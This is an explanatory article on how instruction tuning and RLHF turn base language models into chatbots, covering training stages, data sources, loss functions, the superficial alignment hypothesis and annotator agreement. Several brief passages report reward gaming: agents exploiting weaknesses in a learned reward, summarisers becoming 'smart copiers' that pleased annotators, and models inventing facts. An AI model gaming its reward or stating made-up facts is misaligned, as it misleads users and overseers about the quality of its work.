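# Instruction tuning and RLHF in chatbots: how they work, whether users are better served, and what they miss

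## From predicting text to answering a user

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turn a language model, which predicts text, into a chatbot that answers people. Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of requests and good replies. RLHF then trains it on human judgments about which replies are better. OpenAI used both to make ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and developers have used some version of them for most leading chatbots since. Developers often call these chatbots user-centric or human-aligned, but how well they serve their users is harder to establish, because the training rewards replies for winning the approval of particular people at a particular moment.

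### What a base model does with a question

Both methods start from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Lecture 1*, which accompanies Nathan Lambert's textbook *The RLHF Book*, puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens. To write, the model gives every possible next token a probability, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

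A model trained this way continues a text the way similar texts continue, and nothing in the training marks a question as something to answer. On the web, a question often stands next to other questions, in a quiz, an exam paper or a forum index. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. According to Fortune (2022), customers of GPT-3, a base model to which OpenAI sold access, might ask it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and get back more requests of the same kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, shows GPT-3 continuing a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog with three more story assignments,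 and a question about the purpose of a list in some computer code with four multiple-choice options labelled A to D.

The base model can often produce the answer anyway. GPT-3 answered the question about the code roughly half the time. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got base models to behave like assistants without extra training by placing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, says the tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. Lambert has argued something similar but now expects it to hold only for light tuning, since the leading developers spend far more on these later stages than they once did. Base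 models have also become more flexible through better mixtures of data and a late phase of text prediction known as midtraining, so a recent one may well answer the question about France.

Suppose someone types, "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?" The replies below are invented, but each is plausible for its stage of training.

| Model | A plausible reply |
|---|---|
| Base model | "My landlord wants to raise the rent in the middle of the lease. What can I do? My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I do? See all 212 questions in Housing." |
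| Instruction-tuned model | "You can write to your landlord and ask for the deposit back. If the landlord refuses, you can file a claim in a small claims court." |
| RLHF model | "That's frustrating, but you have options. Start by writing to your landlord: ask for the deposit by a set date, or for an itemised list of deductions. Keep a copy, along with your lease and any photos from the day you moved out. If the date passes, a small claims court is often the next step. The rules vary from place to place, so where do you live? I can help you draft the letter." |

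Instruction tuning makes the model reliably reply to the request, which is the main difference between the first row and the second. The third reply is warmer and fuller, puts the steps in order and asks for a missing fact. Lambert similarly credits instruction tuning with the question-and-answer format and RLHF with the tone and style that people now expect. The division is less clear in real models, because developers can also write warmth and follow-up questions into the example replies used for instruction tuning. A reader can't tell from the third reply's style whether its advice is right for where the tenant lives.

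### The stages of training

The training sequence that Ouyang and colleagues described for InstructGPT became standard. First, pretraining produces the base model. Then annotators, people paid by the developer to write or judge replies, write good replies to sample requests. The model learns to predict those replies token by token, just as it learned to predict web pages. This is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the tuned model generates several replies to the same request, and annotators pick the better of two or rank the whole set. Each judgment that one reply is better than another is called a comparison. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any reply a numerical score that predicts what annotators would choose. It replaces annotators in the last stage, reinforcement learning, which needs far more judgments than people could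 supply. In this stage, the chatbot writes replies to new requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from. Developers can then collect comparisons on the new model's replies and repeat the process.

The reward model predicts how much people will approve of an answer, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to raise that predicted score. A higher score does not guarantee that the answer is helpful or true (Aalto University, *Instruction Tuning and RLHF*, course page).

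### From simulated robots to general assistants

Learning from human comparisons was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to chatbots. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. People know a good result when they see one but would struggle to define it in terms of the robot's sensors. The researchers instead showed a person two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward function on the answers and trained the agent to maximise that reward. They used comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some of the tasks, and because a person can recognise good behaviour without being able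 to demonstrate it. The annotators took three to five seconds over a typical pair and judged less than 1% of what the agent did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. However, people had to keep giving feedback while the agent trained, or it could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the method to text with a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. When the task was to continue a passage in a particular style, such as cheerful or vividly descriptive, 5,000 human judgments were enough for annotators to prefer the tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 judgments, the models had become what the authors called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble.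 Annotators were told to penalise inaccuracy but were not told to penalise copying, and some seem to have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. They preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, but liked them no better than the first three sentences of the article. The authors drew a lesson that applies to every later chatbot: when the same annotators train and test a model, a good result shows that the model fits their judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what matters.

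One remedy was to manage the annotators more closely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave theirs detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. Annotators then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). One resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human examples. Some of this advantage came from the tuned models writing longer summaries, but the largest tuned model still won about 65% of the time after correcting for length. The researchers still set the standard, however, since they defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments" and hired annotators to apply that standard at scale.

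In 2022 two companies extended the method from summarization to general assistants, which have to handle whatever people ask. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to requests from OpenAI's customers, and annotators strongly preferred the resulting model to GPT-3. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had annotators hold open-ended conversations with the model and choose between two replies at every step. In one version of the training, they updated the model roughly every week on new comparisons. Hugging Face's survey of the first assistants, *What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?* (2023), lists Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3 as trained without RLHF and DeepMind's Sparrow as trained with it. RLHF prevailed commercially with ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained using the same methods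 as InstructGPT, apart from small differences in data collection.

### Rewards from other sources

Annotators' comparisons are now one source of reward among several. For some requests, a computer can check the answer and use the result as the reward, either by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or by running a program against tests. Lambert traces the name for this, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to Tülu 3, an open model from 2024. Tülu 3's developers used it in a small final stage of about 10,000 requests, after training on about a million preference pairs. Such rewards were central to the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, but its developers still finished with a mixed stage that included reward models for general preferences. In several 2026 recipes, developers train separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3, and then merge their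 skills into one chatbot.

Developers also replace some of the human judges with AI. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced for its chatbot Claude, a language model uses written principles to compare replies, and its choices replace some of the annotators' comparisons. Other developers have an AI judge score a reply against a rubric, a checklist for the specific request. Written rules were in use before Constitutional AI. Hugging Face notes that Google had already tuned LaMDA on conversations that people had labelled according to a set of safety rules.

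Checkable rewards have helped most in mathematics and programming. They help little with the tenant's question, where the open choices are how much to say, what tone to use, and whether to ask something first. People, or models used in their place, still judge those choices.

### Four meanings of serving the user

Saying that a chatbot serves its user can mean that it does what the user asked, that annotators prefer its responses, that the user is satisfied, or that the user benefits. All four are often true together, as when a chatbot writes a clear and correct letter to the landlord, but a developer needs separate evidence for each.

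Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical treatment of what AI systems should align with, distinguishes following an instruction from following the intention behind it. It reports broad agreement among technical researchers that very literal obedience is not the goal. But intentions can also rest on a mistake, as when a tenant wants a letter that cites a law from another country.

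RLHF directly trains a model to produce replies that annotators prefer, and annotators are not the users, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. Their annotators had to guess what a user wanted from the text of the request alone, without seeing the setting in which the reply would appear. The roughly 40 annotators, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those annotators and the researchers, and not with human values at large.

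Measuring satisfaction rightly lets the person who asked judge the reply, but they may judge it before they know the outcome. A tenant can leave the conversation pleased and lose the claim two months later. People's choices can also be misleading. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), summarising Gabriel's analysis, lists the objections that people have preferences for things that harm them, and that preferences adapt to circumstances and so reveal little about what people really want or deserve. The company that pays for a model may also be building a product for somebody else. Ouyang and colleagues mention a customer who wants to maximise the time people spend on a platform, which those people may not want.

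Benefit, the most demanding of the four, means that the tenant recovers the deposit or learns in good time that there is no case. Such outcomes come late, and developers don't see them. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a benefit, at the risk of overriding what the user wants. It is therefore reasonable for developers to work with preferences instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers what seems the most defensible way to do so. People construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for those things but should not themselves be the target. On this view, an annotator's choice or a user's thumbs-up is evidence of benefit, and the practical question is how reliable that evidence remains when training optimizes heavily for it.

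### Helpful, honest and harmless

Developers of the early assistants needed a working standard before anyone had settled such questions, and the one that caught on came from Askell and colleagues. They called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and chose these criteria because they are simple and memorable and cover most of what people want from an assistant. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks and redirects an ill-informed request. An honest assistant gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time, and does not misstate its own abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice. They added that what counts as harm varies between cultures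 and situations, and that whoever deploys the system is responsible for how they define the terms.

Researchers have used "helpful" to mean different things, even within this small literature. Askell and colleagues use it in their main text to mean performing the task well, but in their appendix to mean always trying to do what is in people's best interests. Ouyang and colleagues measured it mainly by which replies annotators preferred, and Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators interpret the word themselves. A claim that training made a model more helpful therefore usually rests on annotators' preferences, whatever the reader takes the word to mean.

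The other two criteria, honesty and harmlessness, were harder to measure. Nobody could directly observe what a model "believes", so Ouyang and colleagues tested whether its statements were true, which is only part of honesty. They also stopped asking annotators whether a reply was potentially harmful, because annotators had to guess too much about how someone would use it. Instead, they asked about specifics such as violent content. Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty in training because they expected other techniques to work better.

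The criteria also conflict. Askell and colleagues thought that conflicts affecting only one person, such as whether to tell them a painful truth, might disappear when one considers what is best for that person overall. Conflicts between people would remain, as when someone asks for help building a bomb to use on others. Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by collecting one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another in which annotators tried to provoke harmful replies. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, but training on both largely resolved this. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, then asked annotators to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

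The "helpful, honest, and harmless" standard is still used, although the models it was written for have been replaced. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) judged it especially useful for chatbots at their current stage, but asked whether three values are enough and what moral basis they have. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) keeps all three but argues that their order of priority should depend on the context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses the standard in its instructions for grading an assistant's stated goals. Goals that fit the standard count as aligned, and a goal of maximising reward or score counts as misaligned.

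## Instruction tuning from example replies

Instruction tuning starts with requests like the ones the chatbot will receive. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of them from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model and had seen a notice that OpenAI might train on their data. The researchers deleted near-duplicates and personal details, and kept at most 200 requests per customer. People rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so annotators made up the requests for the first version, basing some on the uses that people had described when they joined OpenAI's waiting list. Annotators also wrote the example replies, for about 13,000 requests in all.

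Developers now rely more on replies written by other models. The chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* in Lambert's *RLHF Book* notes that sets of about 10,000 human-written examples were the state of the art soon after ChatGPT came out. Large sets of model-written examples now work best on most tasks, and the chapter suggests that about a million requests make a good basis for later training.

### Marking up the conversation

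A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so software has to turn a conversation into one, following rules called a chat template. The template wraps each message in special tokens that mark where it starts and ends and whose it is. The roles are usually system (standing instructions from the developer, such as the date or a tone to adopt), user and assistant. When the tenant from the earlier example asks about the deposit, the model receives the system message, then the question marked as the user's, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. It then generates tokens until it produces the marker that ends a turn, and the software stops it. Templates differ between models. The one in *Apertus* (2025), which documents an openly released multilingual model, adds a developer message that lists the tools the model can use.

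Learning when to stop is a larger part of instruction tuning than it sounds. Untuned GPT-3 often produced irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on past the end of an answer. In an exercise in The RLHF Book, the reader tunes a one-billion-parameter base model. At first the model rambles, repeats the request and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers and ends them properly.

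### The training loss

Training then works much as it did in pretraining. For each token of the example reply, the model incurs a penalty that depends on the probability it gave that token. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the standard loss in a form equivalent to this:

$$
L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|y_i|}
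$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ requests, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of its example reply, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in that reply, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that token is about 0.1. The penalty is about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.01. Training changes the model's parameters, $\theta$, to lower the average penalty.

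The sum covers only the reply. The request still affects every probability, but the model is not penalised for failing to predict it. The chatbot's job is to answer the tenant, so it doesn't need to learn to write the tenant's messages. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training on request tokens wastes part of the learning signal and can lead the model to memorise requests. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the software excludes the request by finding where the assistant's turn begins and giving every earlier token a label that the loss ignores. In longer conversations, developers train on either all the assistant's turns or only the last.

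Leaving out the request is conventional but not always the best choice. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that when the training replies were short, giving request tokens a small weight improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) reports that training on the request helps most when requests are long and replies brief, or when examples are few, possibly because it reduces overfitting. Chatterjee and colleagues tuned five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights, and the standard choice never had the best average score. The best combination beat it by 6.55% on average, but that figure is inflated because the best of the 35 was picked for each model and dataset after the benchmark results were in. The gains ranged from under 0.5% to 20%, and the best weights changed from case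 to case, so a developer couldn't just copy them.

### Where the examples come from

The first large instruction-tuning collections reused public datasets that researchers had built to test language software. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten templates for each to turn its entries into instructions. A film review labelled "positive" could become a question about whether the reviewer liked the film, or a request to write a favourable review. They called the resulting 137-billion-parameter model FLAN and tested it on kinds of task excluded from its training. It beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. Versions trained on the same data without natural instructions did much worse. But for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning hurt performance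 on unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that the training tasks might have used up the small models' capacity.

Size alone can't explain whether instruction tuning helps on new tasks, because T0, with 11 billion parameters, improved on every held-out dataset. Webson, Raffel and colleagues described T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They collected its instructions from 36 contributors, whom they encouraged to vary their style. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets despite being about 16 times smaller, and training on more wordings per dataset made it less sensitive to how someone phrased a request. T0 also had a different architecture from FLAN, so we can't tell from comparing the two which difference mattered.

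FLAN and T0 showed that a model trained to follow many instructions can also follow new ones. But researchers had chosen the training tasks partly because they were easy to score, and OpenAI's customers mostly asked for other things. In one set of customer requests, 45.6% were for generated text, such as a story, and only 3.5% were for classification. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of GPT-3 models tuned on FLAN or T0 data.

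Replies written by annotators fit such requests better but cost more. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) instead had GPT-3 generate most of its own training set. They and their lab colleagues wrote 175 tasks to start the pool. Their software then repeatedly prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two generated, to produce more. GPT-3 also generated inputs and answers, and the software discarded instructions that too closely resembled earlier ones. This produced about 52,000 instructions. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 200, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct. Still, tuning on this set raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just short of the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. The score measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, so some of the gain may come from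 GPT-3 learning to stop once it has answered.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples chosen for quality: 400 highly rated answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit, 50 tasks from an existing collection, and 200 requests they wrote and answered themselves. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with others on 300 test requests. They preferred GPT-4's reply 57% of the time and judged LIMA's at least as good the other 43%. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. In tests on a smaller model, more varied requests and better replies improved the results, but adding more examples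 of the same kind made little difference.

### An open recipe

These collections are now mostly out of use, though parts of them survive in current training sets. Leading developers rarely publish their training sets, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists every source of the 2.15 million examples used to tune Olmo 3 Instruct, a chatbot that answers without first writing out its reasoning. To choose the mix, the researchers tuned the older OLMo 2 on a base set of 100,000 examples and then added one source at a time. The table groups the sources and gives a score before and after such an addition where the researchers reported one.

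| Kind of example | Number | Share | Effect of adding this kind in the OLMo 2 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 470,454 | 22% | Not reported |
| Chat and precise instructions | 446,371 | 21% | Chat, from real conversations: 5.8 to 19.2. Precise instructions: 61.7 to 74.1 |
| Coding | 328,614 | 15% | Coding: 23.2 to 26.8 |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 13% | Competition mathematics: 6.6 to 14.2 |
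| Tool use | 227,579 | 11% | Not reported |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5% | Average of eight general tests: 29.0 to 27.0 |
| Science | 103,825 | 5% | General knowledge: 50.0 to 53.4 |
| Many languages | 99,987 | 5% | Average of eight general tests: 29.0 to 29.1 |
| FLAN tasks | 89,981 | 4% | Mixed reasoning: 29.5 to 35.0 |
| Other | 5,069 | Under 1% | Not reported |

Most sources of training examples improved the skill they covered but often weakened another. The mathematics examples lowered the score for following precise instructions from 61.7 to 54.0, and the precise-instruction examples lowered the coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. Adding data for one group of users can therefore make the chatbot worse for another.

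After instruction tuning, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 87.7 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. All the later training raised that score only to 88.8, but it raised the competition mathematics score from 74.4 to 93.4 and the chat score, as judged by another AI model, from 42.2 to 59.8. Ettinger and colleagues give no base-model scores alongside these, so these results don't show how much instruction tuning itself contributed.

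More recent recipes add data checks and specialised models. *InfiX-V1* (November 2026) describes a training set built from public datasets and synthetic records of multi-step tasks. The developers filter the data with fixed rules, by running code, and with models that grade correctness and consistency. They then tune separate models for general tasks, tool use, and software engineering, and finally merge them.

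### Style or knowledge?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis based on their results with LIMA. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, a chatbot can be no more knowledgeable than its base model, however good the example replies are.

Self-Instruct fits this view well. GPT-3 wrote the training answers itself and got many of them wrong, so it is unlikely to have learned many new facts from them. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tested the idea more directly. They trained some models on task descriptions stripped of everything except the allowed outputs, and others on examples that paired inputs with wrong outputs. Both groups did about as well as models trained on the original descriptions and examples.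 Kung and Peng concluded that much of the gain could come from learning the output format and guessing.

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from tasks with right and wrong answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned models from three families on up to 10,000 examples. In mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more. They also tuned one Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics-tuned model solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their replies to the same problems, using the instructions from the LIMA study, it chose the LIMA-tuned model 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-tuned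 model 0.24% of the time.

That result also weakens the original case for the hypothesis, which rested largely on whether people and GPT-4 preferred one reply to another on open-ended requests. Such comparisons can favour a model that writes like a chatbot but is usually wrong. The mathematics result has a weakness too, because the second model was trained on the same kind of problem as the test and learned to break such problems into smaller questions. Some of its advantage may therefore also come from learning a format, though a more useful one.

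Olmo 3 provides a clearer hint that tuning can build skill. Its average score rose from 44.5 to 47.8 when instruction tuning started from a model already tuned on long, written-out reasoning, even though the finished model's replies stayed short and showed no trace of the reasoning format. This version also had more training overall, which may account for part of the difference.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to measure how much of the change from tuning is superficial, meaning that a simple adjustment to the model's output layer can reproduce it. In the study's tests, the superficial part was enough to remove the safety and toxicity problems. It also brought average improvements of 58% in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness, but it did not account for all of the effects of tuning.

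Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides have been using different standards. They ask how much information someone must add to a model before it reaches a given score on a task:

$$
C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}
$$

The complexity $C$ of reaching score $\delta$ on task $T$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that achieves that score with the model. The program might contain a few examples to place before the request, data for further training, or small changes to the parameters. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, whose lengths are upper limits on $C$.

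The programs they found were very short. Untuned base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (around 545 bytes) brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program brought it to 78.4%, and much larger programs did little better. Most of the ability was evidently in the base model already. The researchers generally used base models from before midtraining, the stage when Olmo 3's developers deliberately mix in instructions and worked reasoning, so those additions can't explain the result.

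Reaching a model's best score can take far more. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score in mathematics, 58.4%. After its developers had completed all its later training, including the stages that follow instruction tuning, its best score was 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Part of this change may reflect practice, because the later training included material from the same set of problems.

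On this evidence, the hypothesis holds for a chatbot's manner and a surprisingly large share of its ability, but not for everything tuning can do. A small number of examples makes an existing ability easy to bring out, and a lot of training in a particular skill can extend it. This creates a practical problem for users, because a model can sound like a competent assistant after 100 or 1,000 examples, long before its reasoning is equally good.

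### What imitation leaves out

The loss rewards the model for matching the example's wording, whether or not the base model has learned the fact behind it. Suppose an annotator looks up the rules and writes that a landlord in a certain city has 21 days to return a deposit. If the base model never learned that deadline, training still pushes it to state one. It may then learn to answer such questions with a definite number, even for a city it knows nothing about. This argument follows from how the loss works, and the evidence from InstructGPT is only indirect. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models still made up facts and accepted false premises. But the base model already had the problem, and training as a whole reduced it. On tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, GPT-3 invented information 41% of the time, and InstructGPT, which was also trained with RLHF, did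 so 21% of the time.

One remedy is to include examples in which the assistant looks things up, or declines because it lacks the information or tools it needs. Olmo 3's tool-use examples include both kinds. On a set of short factual questions, its 7-billion-parameter chatbot answered 3.3% correctly from memory and 79.2% with web search.

The model also picks up the habits of whoever wrote the replies. Zhou and colleagues began many of theirs by acknowledging the question, and they rejected forum answers that used the first person or were shorter than 1,200 characters. Because the standard loss counts every reply token equally, long examples have more influence than short ones. By the average lengths they report, the 200 wikiHow articles supplied about half of LIMA's reply tokens, and the 200 replies they wrote themselves supplied about a tenth. When another model writes the replies, the trained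 model picks up that model's habits. Olmo 3's developers replaced answers from older OpenAI models with ones from GPT-4.1, so some of Olmo 3's conversational manner comes from OpenAI's choices.

A single example reply also doesn't show which other replies would be acceptable. Suppose it advises the tenant to write to the landlord first. Calling a tenants' advice line would be a sensible alternative and withholding next month's rent a reckless one, but the loss doesn't distinguish them, since both differ from the example. The size of the penalty doesn't reflect the seriousness of a mistake either, so a wrong deadline may be penalized no more than an unexpected synonym. Zhou and colleagues faced this problem when deciding how long to train LIMA. How well the model predicted held-out text did not match how good its replies were, so they picked the version to keep by hand, using 50 test requests.

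To learn which of two acceptable replies someone would prefer, a model needs to see both replies and a judgment between them. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 had little left to gain from imitating good examples, but its average score still rose from 70.1 to 72.7 when Ettinger and colleagues trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. They took the better reply from a stronger model and the worse one from a weaker model, so no person had to choose between them.

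## What annotators' comparisons measure

To find InstructGPT's 40 or so annotators, OpenAI used Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data.

### The judging task

Ouyang and colleagues first screened candidate annotators with a test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked replies to the same request, wrote replies to delicate requests, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues looked for people who agreed with the researchers' flags and rankings about 75% of the time and whose written replies averaged 6 out of 7. They asked about cultural groups because they wanted a team with varied knowledge but could not legally hire by demographic group.

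Under OpenAI's written guidelines for annotators, a helpful reply answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly, and doesn't ramble. A truthful reply rejects a false premise instead of hedging about it. Truthfulness and harmlessness normally came first in the final evaluations, but even then annotators could favour a much more helpful reply that was only slightly less truthful or harmless. The exception was high-stakes subjects such as medical or legal advice, which would probably include the tenant's question about the deposit. In borderline cases, annotators had to ask themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant.

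The wording of such guidelines can affect how the chatbot talks. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instruction to reward humility about what one knows.

Annotators saw the request beside one reply at a time. They scored each reply from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the replies to that request from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each request had four to nine replies, so one ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. The researchers dropped ties before training, and they usually had only one person judge each comparison to save money.

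Although the annotators gave both scores and rankings, the reward model learned from the rankings. One annotator's 5 may be another's 7, and the same person may become stricter over an afternoon. Comparing two replies avoids this problem because the same person judges both at the same time. But the ranking doesn't show whether either reply was good, since one of two bad replies still ranks first. Comparisons also may not always be more reliable. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed annotators two replies side by side but collected a separate score for each, because earlier research had found that this kind of arrangement gave the best agreement.

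Developers also differ in whether they want trained judgment or personal opinion from annotators. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, gave annotators feedback on their errors and kept only those who agreed closely enough with experts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 people in five countries for their genuine opinions. High agreement is a sign of success in the Polish project, but in the other it could mean that the researchers had missed real differences between people.

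### What agreement can show

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening alone doesn't explain the first group's agreement.

Two people who choose at random between two replies agree half the time. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each annotator finds it independently with probability $p$. Leaving ties aside, they then agree with probability

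$$
p^2 + (1-p)^2
$$

An agreement rate alone doesn't show why annotators disagree. A rate of 73% could result if each annotator was right about 84% of the time, if annotators always agreed on 46% of comparisons and guessed on the other 54%, or if they all had firm views but wanted different things.

Asking the same person to repeat a comparison gives an idea of how stable their preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, so unlike InstructGPT's annotators, they knew what the user had meant. One reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the person, and the other did not. Participants chose the reply they would prefer to receive and said whether it was slightly or much better. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same reply 68.0% of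 the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first rated their choice much better, and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better.

With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points. Still, it suggests that annotators would often disagree even if they all wanted the same thing, because people don't reliably agree with themselves. The researchers discarded the slight preferences and built their reward model on 291 strong ones.

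### Whether there is a preference to measure

Training on comparisons usually assumes that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining people's answers recovers it when they disagree. Combining answers is especially difficult when groups of users want different things. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests the first two assumptions.

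Ghafouri and colleagues begin their argument with survey research. In 1964, Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers, as if they had no opinion. Psychologists have since found that people often form a preference only when asked for one. They may choose A over B but give B the higher score, or judge a treatment differently when they hear "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality". Ghafouri and colleagues therefore sort annotators' responses into four kinds. In each example below, one person gave the same reply different scores out of 100 on different occasions.

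| Kind of response | What happens | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | A polite answer to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
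| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

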